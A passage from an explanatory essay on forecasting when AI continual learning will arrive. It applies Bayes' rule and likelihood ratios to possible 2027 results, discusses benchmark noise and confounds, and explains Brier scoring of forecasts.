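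She can picture 100 such situations. The lab has a method in 30 of them and no method in 70. If the result appears in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, it appears 24 times with a method and 14 times without one. She has seen the result, so only those 38 situations remain, and the lab has a method in 24 of them, or 63%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

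$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{30}{70}\times 4=\frac{12}{7}$$

Odds of 12 to 7 correspond to a probability of 12/19, again 63%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

The same rule can revise the weights on the three speed cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026) quotes a revised stock-market filing in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Suppose such a warning had a 20% chance of appearing in the low-speed case, 40% in the middle case and 70% in the high case. The weights would move from 25%, 50% and 25% to about 12%, 47% and 41%, and the method forecast for 2031 would rise from 34% to 38%. That rise is slightly too large, because METR's data on faster research came from the same company and has already affected the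 multipliers.

### What different observations are worth

The next table applies Bayes' rule to things that might happen during 2027. The second and third columns are judgements of how likely each is, depending on whether someone reaches the method milestone by the end of 2031. The last column shows how the 34% would change after that observation alone.

| Observation during 2027 | If reached by 2031 | If not | Likelihood ratio | New chance |
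|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab announces that it has solved continual learning, without test results | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 38% |
| A striking paper covers a small model or only a few updates | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 37% |
| A system that uses notes doubles the best gain on *Continual Learning Bench* | 50% | 45% | 1.1 | 36% |
| A system that updates its weights clearly leads that benchmark | 30% | 10% | 3 | 61% |
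| An outside group repeats a result with 100 varied updates and little loss on a model of about 10 billion weights | 40% | 8% | 5 | 72% |
| A lab publishes such a result for a frontier-scale model, which outsiders have yet to test | 30% | 2% | 15 | 89% |
| None of the last three happens | 45% | 85% | 0.53 | 21% |

An announcement should change the forecast only slightly, because a lab with a partial method, or with a good system of notes that it markets as continual learning, would want to tell customers about it just as a lab with a sound method would. Similarly, Sutton would probably have sounded just as confident in his interview with Sequoia Capital whether a solution to forgetting was two years away or twenty. An announcement should count for more if it comes with something that a lab without a method couldn't easily provide, such as access for outside testers.

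**Striking papers** appear often enough that one more is weak evidence. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), they gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers to math problems and a programming workspace with the training tools disabled. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

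The title sounds very close to continual learning, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The experiment may be better evidence about the speed of AI research than about forgetting. The Rio Times also describes an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. If AI systems can repair networks this directly, researchers may be able to test ideas for preventing forgetting much faster.

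Google's sleep method is a stronger example because it handles a sequence of lessons. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* explains that the model stores recent lessons in small new expert modules, so it can grow with each sleep. A test with a hundred sleeps would show whether the model stays small enough to run and still picks the right module. That would be far more informative than another test with two or three languages.

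Small rises in benchmark gains are often noise. Asawa and colleagues measured the best gain on *Continual Learning Bench* as 25.4%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, but another system's margin was 9.1 points. A new system with a margin that wide would need a gain of about 35% for its lead to be clearly more than luck.

How much a rise in the score should change the forecast also depends on its source. Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into what it carried over when conditions changed and what it relearned afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history in its input carried over almost nothing, so nearly all its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. A rise in that part of the score would be weak evidence that a system can keep what it has learned.

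Help from the testers can also look like learning. On *AhaBench* (2026), which gives agents different experience before the same test, experience clearly helped one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, raising its score by about 12.6 points. But every model lost much of its gain when the testers stopped giving hints. On *Continual Learning Exam*, letting agents revise failed work after feedback raised the typical completion rate by 5.3 points. A forecaster should therefore check that the test rules stayed the same before treating a higher score as progress.

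*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) ranks test designs by the strength of their evidence. A test that uses a fixed history can show only that the system remembers and uses information. If the system writes its own records during the test, the result can show that it accumulates them. The best evidence comes from a system that gets feedback, does better on later tasks and beats an otherwise identical system that had no such experience. Feedback from real outcomes or users counts for more than the system's own reflections, which it may store and later treat as facts.

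A year without progress is also evidence. If the method milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the 8% for that year is ruled out, and the chance for the rest of the period to 2031 is 26/92, or 28%. The table's 21% is lower because it applies only if none of the encouraging intermediate results appeared either.

The table's figures imply a 71% chance that none of the three strong results will appear in 2027, in which case the forecast falls to 21%. There is a 29% chance that at least one will appear, and the forecast then rises to 65% on average. Weighted by these chances, the average of 21% and 65% is 34%, which is the current forecast. The two must match, because a forecaster who expects the forecast to rise on average should raise it now. Most years will therefore bring a modest cut and a few will bring a large rise, so a run of small cuts doesn't mean that the original forecast was too optimistic.

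A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. A lab's announcement, its paper and ten news stories about the paper are close to one observation, and multiplying in a separate likelihood ratio for each would make the forecast too confident. Even an outside replication adds less if she has already seen strong results from the lab, so its ratio should reflect how likely the replication is under each hypothesis given those results. Writing down the ratios before the year begins also helps, because an exciting result tends to look more decisive on the day it appears.

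### Scoring the forecast

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-o)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 8% scores 0.0064 if the event doesn't happen and 0.8464 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

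Suppose two forecasters answer three questions about 2027, with these invented results:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a weight-updating system lead *Continual Learning Bench*? | yes | 40% | 0.360 | 10% | 0.810 |
| Does a lab announce that it has solved continual learning? | yes | 80% | 0.040 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Does anyone reach the method milestone? | no | 25% | 0.063 | 8% | 0.006 |
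| **Average** | | | **0.154** | | **0.355** |

Over all three questions, Ana did much better than Ben, who did worse than someone who said 50% each time. Ben looks like the better forecaster if judged only on the question people care about most.

Three questions are still far too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, where lower is better. On a single question, the worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It would take about 340 independent questions like this one for the expected gap between their total scores to be twice as large as the typical variation from luck.

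Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues make the same point about 70% and 60% forecasts in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They had AI agents write 1,499 questions to get a large enough sample. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 0.149.

There aren't hundreds of independent questions to ask about continual learning. The method milestone's deadlines in 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035 all concern one event, so a forecaster who is wrong about its date may get several of them wrong together. If someone reaches the milestone in 2028, the example's 16% will get a bad score of 0.71, but that doesn't by itself show the forecast was poor, because events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six. A better test is to make many smaller predictions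 about benchmark scores, model releases and replications every few months and score them together.
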